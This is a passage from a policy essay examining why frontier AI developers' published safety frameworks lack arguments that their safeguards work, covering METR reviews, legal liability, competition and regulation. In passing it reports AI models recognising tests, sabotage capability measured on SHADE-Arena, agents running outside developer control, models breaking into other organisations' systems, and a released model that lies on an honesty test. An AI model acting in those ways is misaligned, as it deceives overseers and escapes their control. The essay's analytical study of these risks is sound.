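If secrecy were the main reason that arguments are missing, someone who read the private version should find the complete argument there. METR's reviews of Anthropic give little sign of this. In 2025, METR found the analysis mostly adequate to support the conclusion that the risk of sabotage was low, but Anthropic had made most of that case in the public text. The redacted passages in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. After reading them, METR's two main objections were still that Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model recognised tests and that it had little evidence about the upper limits of the model's abilities. METR also received non-public evidence for its review of the section on automated research, and still found the case inadequate.

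Private information strengthened the argument in places, but much of it came from correspondence rather than the redacted passages. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about the Claude Opus 4.6 report. At first, METR saw a significant gap in the information about whether Anthropic's training exercises rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of the exercises, and METR downgraded the problem to a minor one. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the exercises, and that Anthropic had done a basic human check of whether these looked more worrying than the rest. METR included this information in its public review, so it was evidently not too sensitive to publish.

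The correspondence also revealed weaknesses. Anthropic had tested the model on SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can complete a hidden task undetected. Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The lower performance is reassuring because it suggests the model is less capable of sabotage, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in other experiments.

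METR's 2025 review suggests that a company can publish more once a reviewer asks for it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. The totals aren't directly comparable, because some of the issues in the published version were new. But METR says that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the problems it had raised, so secrecy had not been what kept Anthropic from addressing them.

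METR's three reviews are a small sample, and they all concern Anthropic, which publishes more than most companies. They cover sabotage and automated research but not Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where publication could do the most harm. The reviews therefore can't show whether Anthropic has a more complete private argument about its biological filter, or whether a company that shows its work to nobody has an excellent argument.

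METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extends the evidence beyond Anthropic to Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies could run without their developers' control. METR states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. This makes it less likely that secret passages would have changed the result. It does not show whether Google, Meta or OpenAI has a complete argument in private, because METR made its own assessment rather than checking an argument that each company had written.

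### Companies that do not mention a private argument

The need for secrecy can't explain why a framework doesn't even say that a confidential argument exists. A company could write that it has estimated the remaining risk, that an outside reviewer has read the estimate, and that it is withholding the details because they describe weaknesses in its filter. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this. Even a company that files its argument confidentially with the European Union's AI Office could say publicly that it has done so.

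If Google DeepMind produces the safety case it promised in 2025 but doesn't publish it, a need for secrecy could be the reason. That explanation is much less plausible for Meta and xAI, which didn't promise a safety case or any similar argument.

Companies appealed to secrecy more loosely in their replies to GuideLight's August 2026 scorecard. They said the scorecard missed measures they had not disclosed, but they did not describe those measures. Their claim may well be true, since a grader can't credit a safeguard it doesn't know about. But without more detail, readers can't tell a company with strong hidden safeguards from one with none. The companies could have named the kind of measure, or an outsider who had checked it, without revealing how it works. Even a full list of their measures would not have been an argument that the measures work.

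## Testing the explanation that arguments create legal exposure

A definite claim that a mitigation works can be proven wrong, which makes it useful both to readers and to someone suing the developer. A lawyer reviewing a draft may therefore prefer a sentence that nobody can disprove.

A company might say of its filter that "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" or that "we apply appropriate safeguards". In a hypothetical case, testers try 1,000 known attacks before release and four succeed. Six months later a new jailbreak spreads, and for two weeks 5% of attacks succeed. Someone uses the model's answers to injure people. The company's legal position then depends partly on which of the two sentences it published.

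### Consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims before they make them. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have at least the level of proof it advertises. The standard is higher for safety claims. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* treats a claim about a product's safety features as unlawful unless the company has, and relies on, competent and reliable scientific evidence.

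"Fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" is an objective claim about safety, so the company needed to have evidence for it by the day it published the claim. Four successful attacks in 1,000 independent tests would just support it, because the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.9%. With five, the bound would be slightly above 1%, even though the observed rate would be 0.5%.

The word "attacks" is a bigger problem. Readers may take it to include attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the tests covered only known ones. The FTC requires an advertiser to have the level of support that its advertisement communicates to readers, so the company might need evidence for the broader claim, which it can't have.

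"We apply appropriate safeguards" is closer to what lawyers call puffery. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, counts statements that nobody could prove true or false as puffery. Advertisers need no evidence for puffery, but the Association of National Advertisers (2024) warns that the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. "Appropriate safeguards" probably means nothing in particular on a billboard, but in a technical report, next to a list of tests, it may imply that the company tested its safeguards and found them adequate. If the company had not, the sentence could be deceptive too.

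The FTC has acted against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, so a safety framework may not be exempt just because it isn't an advertisement. The requirement that a claim matter to customers is a more serious limit on such cases. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not care how well it resists people planning a biological attack.

Consumers themselves may also be able to sue. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, said in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* that consumers could use the disclosures the law requires as evidence of unfair and deceptive trade practices. Her comment supports the idea that publishing creates legal exposure, but she doesn't compare precise disclosures with vague ones.

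### Investors and injured people

A company that sells shares can be liable to investors for a false statement about something important to them. Under the main federal fraud rule, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If the company in the example repeated its 1% figure to investors during the two weeks when it knew the rate was 5%, they would have a specific false statement to cite. Courts often dismiss phrases like "appropriate safeguards" as too vague for an investor to rely on, but that defence would be weaker if the executives knew that someone had switched the filter off.

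Companies going public also have to warn investors about what could go wrong. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Such a warning protects the company if the loss occurs, without committing it to anything. An argument that a mitigation works exposes the company, because it reassures investors and may later prove false. But every company that sells shares to the public lists risk factors, so the prospectus is weak evidence of why Anthropic words its safety documents as it does.

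Someone injured in the attack would more likely sue for negligence. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen, and that this failure caused the injury even though a criminal carried out the attack. If the company has written "Fewer than 1% of attacks succeed", that helps them prove the harm was foreseeable, because the company has admitted that some attacks succeed, which it would not have done by writing "We apply appropriate safeguards". If people make a million attempts a year, that rate could mean almost 10,000 successes, and the victim's lawyer would give the jury that number.

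The vague sentence protects the company less than it seems, because plaintiffs in a US lawsuit can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They would find the four successful attacks whether or not the company had published them. To avoid this, the company would have to skip testing or keep no records, and a jury would probably think worse of a company that released a model without testing its filter.

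The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A plaintiff might quote this, but a finding doesn't create a right to sue.

### Breaking a promise in one's own framework

SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) penalizes large developers that don't comply with their own framework, make prohibited statements, or don't publish required documents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

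The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects, but the developer writes the commitments and so largely decides what would count as breaking them. A company that promises that fewer than 1% of attacks will succeed arguably breaks its framework during the two weeks when 5% succeed. If it promises appropriate safeguards instead, the attorney general has to argue that a filter was inappropriate even though it passed its tests.

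A developer with a better filter could even end up worse off than a rival with a worse one. If it promises to let through at most 1% of attacks and lets through 2%, it has broken its framework, while a rival that promises "appropriate safeguards" and lets through 10% may have complied. Of the four routes, this one gives developers the clearest incentive to be vague.

California could have written a law without this effect. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have held large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models. When liability depends on the harm, a company gains much less by promising little. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

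California may now also reduce the reward for vagueness by setting baseline standards itself. In November 2026, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* reported that Newsom had released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set these standards. A developer could not lower a state standard by wording its own framework loosely.

The penalty itself is small for these companies. The duty to publish a framework applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of paying that penalty each year, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, less than the salary of one AI researcher. The bad publicity, and the private lawsuits that might follow, could cost far more.

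A violation may also go unnoticed. A precise promise makes a violation easier to recognise, but only if somebody learns what happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a late change also requires developers to report the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights only if it leads to injury or death.

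California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover breaches of the developer's framework. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to report numbers as findings in a system card or risk report rather than commit to them in its framework. This could explain why frameworks lack numerical safeguard thresholds, but not why a company would also leave the numbers out of its later reports.

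### Precise wording that carries less risk

The company in the example could also write, "In our tests in May, 4 of 1,000 attacks using known methods succeeded." No later jailbreak can make that statement false. Anthropic reported the automated tests of its filter in much this way in 2025.

A promise can be worded just as carefully. The framework could say that if the measured success rate of attacks rises above 1%, the company will restrict access within five days until it has repaired the filter. The company would then break its promise only by failing to act, not because an attacker found a way past the filter. The company could also present its conclusion about residual risk as a judgement, and state the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would change it.

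Lawyers would still have concerns about an argument written like this. A judgement can mislead if the company leaves out evidence against it, and a longer document contains more statements to defend. Incentives inside a company may also favour silence, because a lawyer is more likely to be blamed for approving a sentence that later appears in a lawsuit than for an argument that was never published. These concerns justify careful wording, but they don't make it legally impossible to publish an efficacy argument.

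### A documented argument as a defence

Legal exposure can also push a company to argue that its mitigations work. Axios' *AI+* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to identify risks, test for them and build protections before anyone is hurt. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls the $1 million penalty a high ceiling and expects it to encourage compliance and documentation. That is little for a company with billions in revenue, but good documentation would help any developer defend itself.

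If the injured people sue, a company that recorded its reasoning can show the jury that it considered who might attack, ran its 1,000 tests, asked an outsider to check the reasoning and repaired the filter in two weeks. If the company has only a framework that promises appropriate safeguards, with no record of how anyone decided they were appropriate, the jury might conclude that nobody had checked. Most defendants would rather have the record, although a company that has one could still lose, for instance if its own analysis had warned of the weakness the attacker used and it had released the model anyway.

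That record doesn't have to be public. An internal safety case, written and dated before the release, would show the jury much the same thing, so the defence gives a company a good reason to write the argument but less reason to publish it. If many developers are leaving arguments out of their public reports because of legal advice, we would expect some of them to have good arguments in private.

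Developers also have some legal reasons to publish. Outside critics may find a mistake before it hurts anyone. And once one developer has published a detailed argument, people suing its competitors can use it to show what a careful company could have done. They could use Anthropic's 2025 report on its filter this way against another developer that released a similar model with only a list of safeguards.

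Keeping the analysis private is risky too if it contradicts what the company says in public. Li pointed out that SB 53 explicitly gives employees the right to complain to regulators and protects their jobs if they do. An employee who has read an internal estimate that 5% of attacks succeed could report a company that publicly calls its safeguards highly effective. The law firm ZwillGen advises developers that misleading disclosures may now bring civil liability, and that excessive redaction may undercut their disclosures. This is advice to be accurate, and a company could follow it by publishing a careful argument or by saying very little.

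### Evidence of motive

There is only circumstantial evidence that developers leave out arguments that their mitigations work because they fear legal liability. The rules give them a motive, and some of their wording is consistent with it. Direct evidence would be, for example, a lawyer's note asking a colleague to delete a failure rate from a draft. Such notes are normally privileged, so a company can usually refuse to hand them over even in a lawsuit. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that no such notes exist.

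Developers' requests to lawmakers mostly count against the idea that they simply want to avoid legal duties. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on iXBT, describes what the two companies proposed to California in October 2026. Anthropic wanted independent assessors, paid from a state-run fund, to examine developers' safety claims and publish the results. OpenAI wanted outside technical reviewers to examine whether safeguards work, and separate annual audits of whether companies follow their own published rules.

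OpenAI has changed its position since 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. Companies determined to keep their claims away from regulators would be unlikely to ask for such a requirement.

The proposals are weaker evidence than they look. Both companies made them after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, when stricter rules may have seemed likely anyway. A developer can also welcome an inspection without accepting that it should pay if its claims are wrong, and a favourable inspection would help it in court. Anthropic's proposed federal bill is at least as consistent with wanting legal predictability as with wanting scrutiny. Tom's Hardware reports that under the bill only the Commerce Department,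 acting through a federal court in Washington, could stop the release of a model, and only if the model risked causing at least $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI developers may make their lawyers more careful, but it came too late to explain the wording of frameworks the developers published between 2023 and 2025.

### Wording before and after SB 53

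If companies worded their frameworks vaguely to avoid the penalty for breaking them, the frameworks should have become vaguer once companies expected the law. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026), but most of the vague wording is older. In December 2024, more than a year earlier, Karnofsky described companies' commitments as often relatively vague and lacking extensive justification (*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, 2024).

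Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, compares the commitments to an early version of a software product, which a company releases to find its faults and improve it. He expects commitments developed this way to be under-explained and under-justified for a while, and suggests that critics look instead at how often companies revise them and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. On this view, companies write "may" because their plans are provisional, not because they fear lawsuits. If he is right, the wording should become firmer with each revision, so a framework that is just as vague after several versions needs another explanation.

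The range of companies also makes SB 53 an unlikely main cause. The twelve that METR lists as having published frameworks by December 2025 include the small start-up Magic, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. A Californian penalty for large developers can't explain why Magic, like the rest, lacked numerical safeguard thresholds. The older rules on negligence and deceptive claims might still have made its lawyers cautious.

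Anthropic's policy offers the clearest comparison between versions, and it changed in both directions. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the older policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" about a model that reached either of its thresholds for automated AI research. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised the policy and turned many of its promises into recommendations. A company worried about penalties for broken promises might well make such a change.

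But the same revision introduced the Risk Reports, which require Anthropic to publish many more statements that someone could later call misleading. Anthropic also cites a collective action problem, which is a reason unrelated to liability. The penalty may not have been at stake, because a company can publish one document to satisfy the law and keep a separate, voluntary safety policy, as OpenAI has done since May 2026.

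The word "may" also has to be read carefully. In "a future model may learn to evade monitoring", it expresses uncertainty about the world, and a more certain word would be misleading. In "we may commission an external review", it describes a choice that is entirely the company's. Immature science doesn't explain the second use. Legal caution would, but so would a wish to save money, keep the schedule flexible or avoid an argument among managers about whether to have the review.

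Internal documents could help separate these reasons. If a company's internal plan schedules a review for March but its public framework says only that one may take place, it is more likely that lawyers caused the difference. If the internal plan also says "may", the company probably hasn't decided.

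## Testing the explanation that competition discourages it

A developer that argues that its mitigations work has to pay for the tests and may have to delay a release if it misses its own standard, and critics can quote its candid statements against it. A rival that makes no such argument avoids these problems. If customers mostly reward whoever releases the best model first, each company does better by listing its filters without arguing that they work.

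### What an argument costs

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has described the work behind the company's filter against biological misuse. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a public policy that called for it, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

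Most of this effort went into the filter rather than the argument. A company that has already built and tested a filter can describe the results with fairly little extra work. Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 report, found the writing useful because it helped the company see its weakest points. But publication also creates a lasting burden. When staff consider changing the filter or granting an exemption, someone often points out that the company will have to explain the change in its next update. A rival that has published nothing can make the same change without explaining it.

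A clear standard can also hold up a release. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable at cyberattacks. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and notes that OpenAI conceded its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

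OpenAI's reading of the requirement has some basis, because OpenAI lists it in a table of potential responses to long-range autonomy. But the sentence stating the requirement mentions only the model's other dangerous capabilities. If the standard had been more precise, OpenAI might have had to delay the model or admit a breach.

xAI did set a precise standard, and it gave critics something to check. According to Gallagher, the company said it would not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

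### Why competition could favour disclosure

A well-known result in economics gives a reason to expect the opposite. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that competition can force companies to disclose even unflattering facts. Suppose five AI firms sell products with safety levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Customers know these levels but not which firm has which, and they pay more for a safer product. Any firm can prove its level at no cost, and none can lie about it.

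If every firm stays silent, customers assume each one has the average quality of 3. The firm with quality 5 gains by proving its quality. The four silent firms now average 2.5, so the firm with quality 4 gains by disclosing too. That lowers the average to 2, so the firm with quality 3 discloses, and the average falls to 1.5. The firm with quality 2 then discloses, and customers know that the one silent firm is the worst.

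Whether the chain continues depends on the cost of proof and on how much customers pay for safety. Let *m* be the average quality of the firms that are still silent, *v* the amount customers pay for one extra point of safety, and *c* the cost of proof. A firm with quality *q* discloses if

v(q − m) > c

When *v* is 1 and proof costs nothing, the chain reaches the lowest-quality firm. If proof costs 1.2, the firms with qualities 5 and 4 still disclose, because disclosure earns them 2 and 1.5 before that cost. The firm with quality 3 would earn only 1, so it stays silent, as do the two firms below it. If customers pay half as much for safety and proof still costs 1.2, even the best firm would earn only 1, so no firm discloses.

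The chain also breaks if customers can't check the claims. If the firm with quality 1 can claim to be a 5, customers have no reason to believe any firm, so they treat them all as average again.

All of these problems are plausible in frontier AI. Tests with skilled attackers are expensive, few customers could repeat them, and outside reviews like METR's are still rare. Customers also have little reason to pay a developer to keep its model from helping with a biological attack, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

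*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies known for safety may still earn a "trust premium" that attracts customers, business partners and staff, but it doesn't estimate how large the premium is.

The model also assumes that every firm has evidence of its own quality and that customers know this. An AI company may be silent because it never ran the tests, so customers can't conclude from its silence that its safeguards are bad. This gives the company a reason not to test them.

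### Whether rivals followed Anthropic

If the chain worked as Grossman and Milgrom described, other developers should have followed once Anthropic published its argument in May 2025 and its first Risk Report in February 2026. Karnofsky hopes for a similar effect. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, so that a good report from Anthropic would put pressure on rivals to match it. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. In the model, that worry corresponds roughly to the amount customers pay for safety.

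The documents do not clearly show that rivals copied the Risk Reports. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the Safeguards Report, dates from April 2025. OpenAI prepares it for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and may redact or summarise what it tells the public. OpenAI wrote a separate framework in May 2026, but its purpose was to address legal requirements.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out two months after Anthropic's first Risk Report. It still requires a safety case for the most dangerous models, but its description of the process doesn't mention publishing one. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit.

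A few months is not long for a rival to produce such a report, since Anthropic took 20 months to get from its first framework to its first full argument. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the framework much faster, each publishing its own within eight months of Anthropic's. A framework costs much less to produce than test results and an argument built on them, so this pattern looks more like the version of the model in which proof is expensive and the chain stops early.

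### Clauses that compare risk with competitors

Companies also adopted clauses that let them relax their safeguards, or avoid a threshold, because of what competitors do. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic had a narrow exception for emergencies in 2023 and broadened it in October 2024. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft included some version of the idea in February 2025, and OpenAI did in April. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared.

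| Company and version | When competitors matter | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 (2025) | A rival passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 3.0 (2026) | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small | Must compare itself with rivals and explain how the comparison affected its decision |
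| OpenAI, 2 (2025) | A rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements if overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google, 3.1 (2026) | Other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations | May treat the misuse risk added by its own release as "likely low" |
| Meta, 2025 | The threat could happen without Meta's model | Need not treat the model as having reached the critical threshold |

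These clauses change what a company has to argue. To show that absolute risk is acceptable, it mainly has to show that its own safeguards work against the attackers it expects. It can argue that marginal risk is low without showing that its own filter is good, but it must establish that a rival's model is just as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not make a catastrophe more likely.

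The claim about total risk can be false even if the rival has no filter. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the rival's model or may find it hard to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want help with a weapon and 60 of them can get it from the rival. A company that removes its own perfect filter helps the other 40. If each person who gets help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.06 to 0.1. An attacker may also get more from two models than from either one alone.

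Small increases also compound. If five companies each make a decision that raises total risk by 10%, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), even though each could truthfully say it had added little. The reasoning is weaker still for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, there is almost a 2% chance that at least one does, and a rival's dangerous model does nothing to make one's own safer. Google doesn't list competitors' models among its considerations for judging deployment safeguards on a model that can greatly speed up AI research, though it may still match the security that others apply to similar models.

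Each of these comparisons requires information that a company's rivals often keep private. OpenAI promises that, before lowering its own requirements, it will rigorously confirm that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards. That would be hard if the competitor had published only a list of filters. Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies have rigorous ways to evaluate their own mitigations. If companies lack them, judging a rival's mitigations would be even harder.

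OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI must make a public acknowledgement when it lowers the safeguards it requires. A rival's weak filter could therefore make OpenAI's own filter look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce anything.

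Meta's clause about competitors can remove the need for an argument by keeping a model below the threshold, but the one in Anthropic's 2026 version can require a longer argument. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on its small share of that risk to justify continuing, it has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is limited.

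### Karnofsky's case against slowing down alone

In 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own absolute risk acceptable. It argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself, expects some companies close behind the leaders to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and thinks the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. He also doubts that a pause would alarm the public. There might be a long period when Anthropic could neither rule out a danger nor convince anyone else of it, so a pause could look like a false alarm. He thinks a company is more credible in proposing that everyone slow down if it is winning the race.

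He also had practical objections to the old policy. He saw no way to protect Anthropic's models from state-backed attackers within about two years without a long pause or something close to one. Staff therefore felt great pressure to conclude that a model lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't automatically stop the company's work. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

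Karnofsky argues against promising to stop, but he is enthusiastic about publishing the reasoning. If he is right, a strict promise in a competitive market can make a company's argument less honest, because the company has a strong incentive not to conclude that it must stop. But a candid report may change nothing if it has no consequences attached. Karnofsky accepts that the policy doesn't force a company to write a good report, and he relies on committed staff and outside pressure for that.

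Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher, who writes about the findings of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, accepts that this pressure is real. But Gallagher argues that the old requirements were not wrong, and failed because they bound only Anthropic. The article also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

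The disagreement is partly about the effect of applying the old requirements to every company. If no company could have met them within two years, the whole industry would have had to pause. Gallagher's reply is more persuasive to someone who would accept that pause than to someone who thinks, as Karnofsky does, that the same effort could reduce more risk elsewhere.

### Companies under less pressure

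If competition discourages companies from arguing that their mitigations work, companies behind the leaders should argue it more. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five they counted as leading in capabilities had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that ambitious commitments are easier to write for a company under less pressure to carry them out.

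The companies outside the leading group generally scored lower. The median overall score was 21% for the leading five and 16% for the other seven. In risk analysis, the area closest to an efficacy argument, the medians were 21% and 13%. The seven did better only on governance, by 21% to 16%, which a company can document without testing any filter. G42 had the highest overall score among the seven, but SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework.

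The comparison is rough because the seven include Amazon and Microsoft, which clearly face competition too, and because companies with weaker models have less danger to explain. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly at the frontier, yet they had the two highest overall scores and have published more than most of the others about how safeguards should work. We would not expect this if competition alone explained why developers don't argue that their mitigations work.

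### Missing arguments or weaker commitments

The clearest evidence that competition affects developers is about their safety commitments. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. Anthropic gives competitors' behaviour as its reason for one of these changes. But it introduced the Risk Reports in the same revision, so competitive pressure did not stop it from explaining more.

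Competition can still indirectly lead companies to leave out arguments that their mitigations work, because a company has less to prove when its commitment depends on what rivals do. If it can lower its standard when a rival does worse, it may only need to show that its filter is slightly better than the rival's. If its model can count as below the threshold because of a rival's model, as Meta's clause allows, it may never have to discuss the filter.

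## Testing the explanation that no regulator demands proof

If the law made every developer prove that its mitigations work, none could gain an advantage over its rivals by leaving out the proof. Aircraft makers work under such a law. A regulator has to certify a new design before an airline can carry passengers in it, so no manufacturer can save money by skipping the safety analysis. If AI developers leave out their reasoning because no regulator requires it, we should expect them to provide it once a law does.

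How much a developer must explain about its mitigations depends on the law. The company in the earlier example had a filter that stopped 99% of harmful requests, and each attacker could open three accounts. If a law requires the company to describe its mitigations, it can write that it uses a filter and checks identity documents. If a law requires it to follow its own framework, it has to keep doing both. Neither requirement makes it explain how it calculated a risk of one catastrophe in 700 years, or why that risk is acceptable. It has to explain this only if the law requires it to argue that its mitigations are sufficient. A law can also require an independent check, which may cover anything from whether the filter is switched on to whether the whole calculation is sound.

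### What the laws require

| Instrument | In effect | Describe mitigations? | Follow own framework? | Justify that they suffice? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2, 2025, enforceable a year later | To the regulator | Requires no framework | Not in so many words | The regulator may evaluate a model |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published July 10, 2025, voluntary | Yes, in detail to the regulator | Yes | Yes, to the regulator | Outsiders test most new models |
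| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Yes, in public | Yes | No | No, only a description of how the developer uses third parties |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Yes, in public | Yes | No | No |

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, they must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", test their models adversarially, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that did nothing about a serious risk would break the law. But the Article doesn't specify what a company must show to prove it has done enough.

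California's SB 53 nearly requires large developers to argue that their mitigations work. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they approach reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model and using third parties to assess the mitigations' effectiveness. However, they can describe how they conduct such a review without reporting what it found. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

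The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". To comply, a developer would have needed some argument that the risk was reasonable, at least for its own files. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law takes effect only in 2027, so it could have influenced documents from 2025 or 2026 only if developers anticipated it.

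Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with independent checks on AI, but as introduced, neither required developers to undergo them. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Before certifying a model, such a body would have had to be satisfied that the developer had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The developer could then have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. AB 1405 set rules of conduct for AI auditors.

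At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor of internal controls usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so a company with weak procedures can still pass.

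The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't by themselves change a company's behaviour. She also wants standards for measurement and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without a standard, an evaluator could report that 2% of attacks succeed, and the company could reply that this rate is acceptable.

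### The justification in the European Code

Of these instruments, only the European Code explicitly requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet its duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Companies can choose whether to follow the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed it another way.

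Of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, seven have signed the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta has not signed, so it has to show compliance by other means for any of its models that fall under Article 55.

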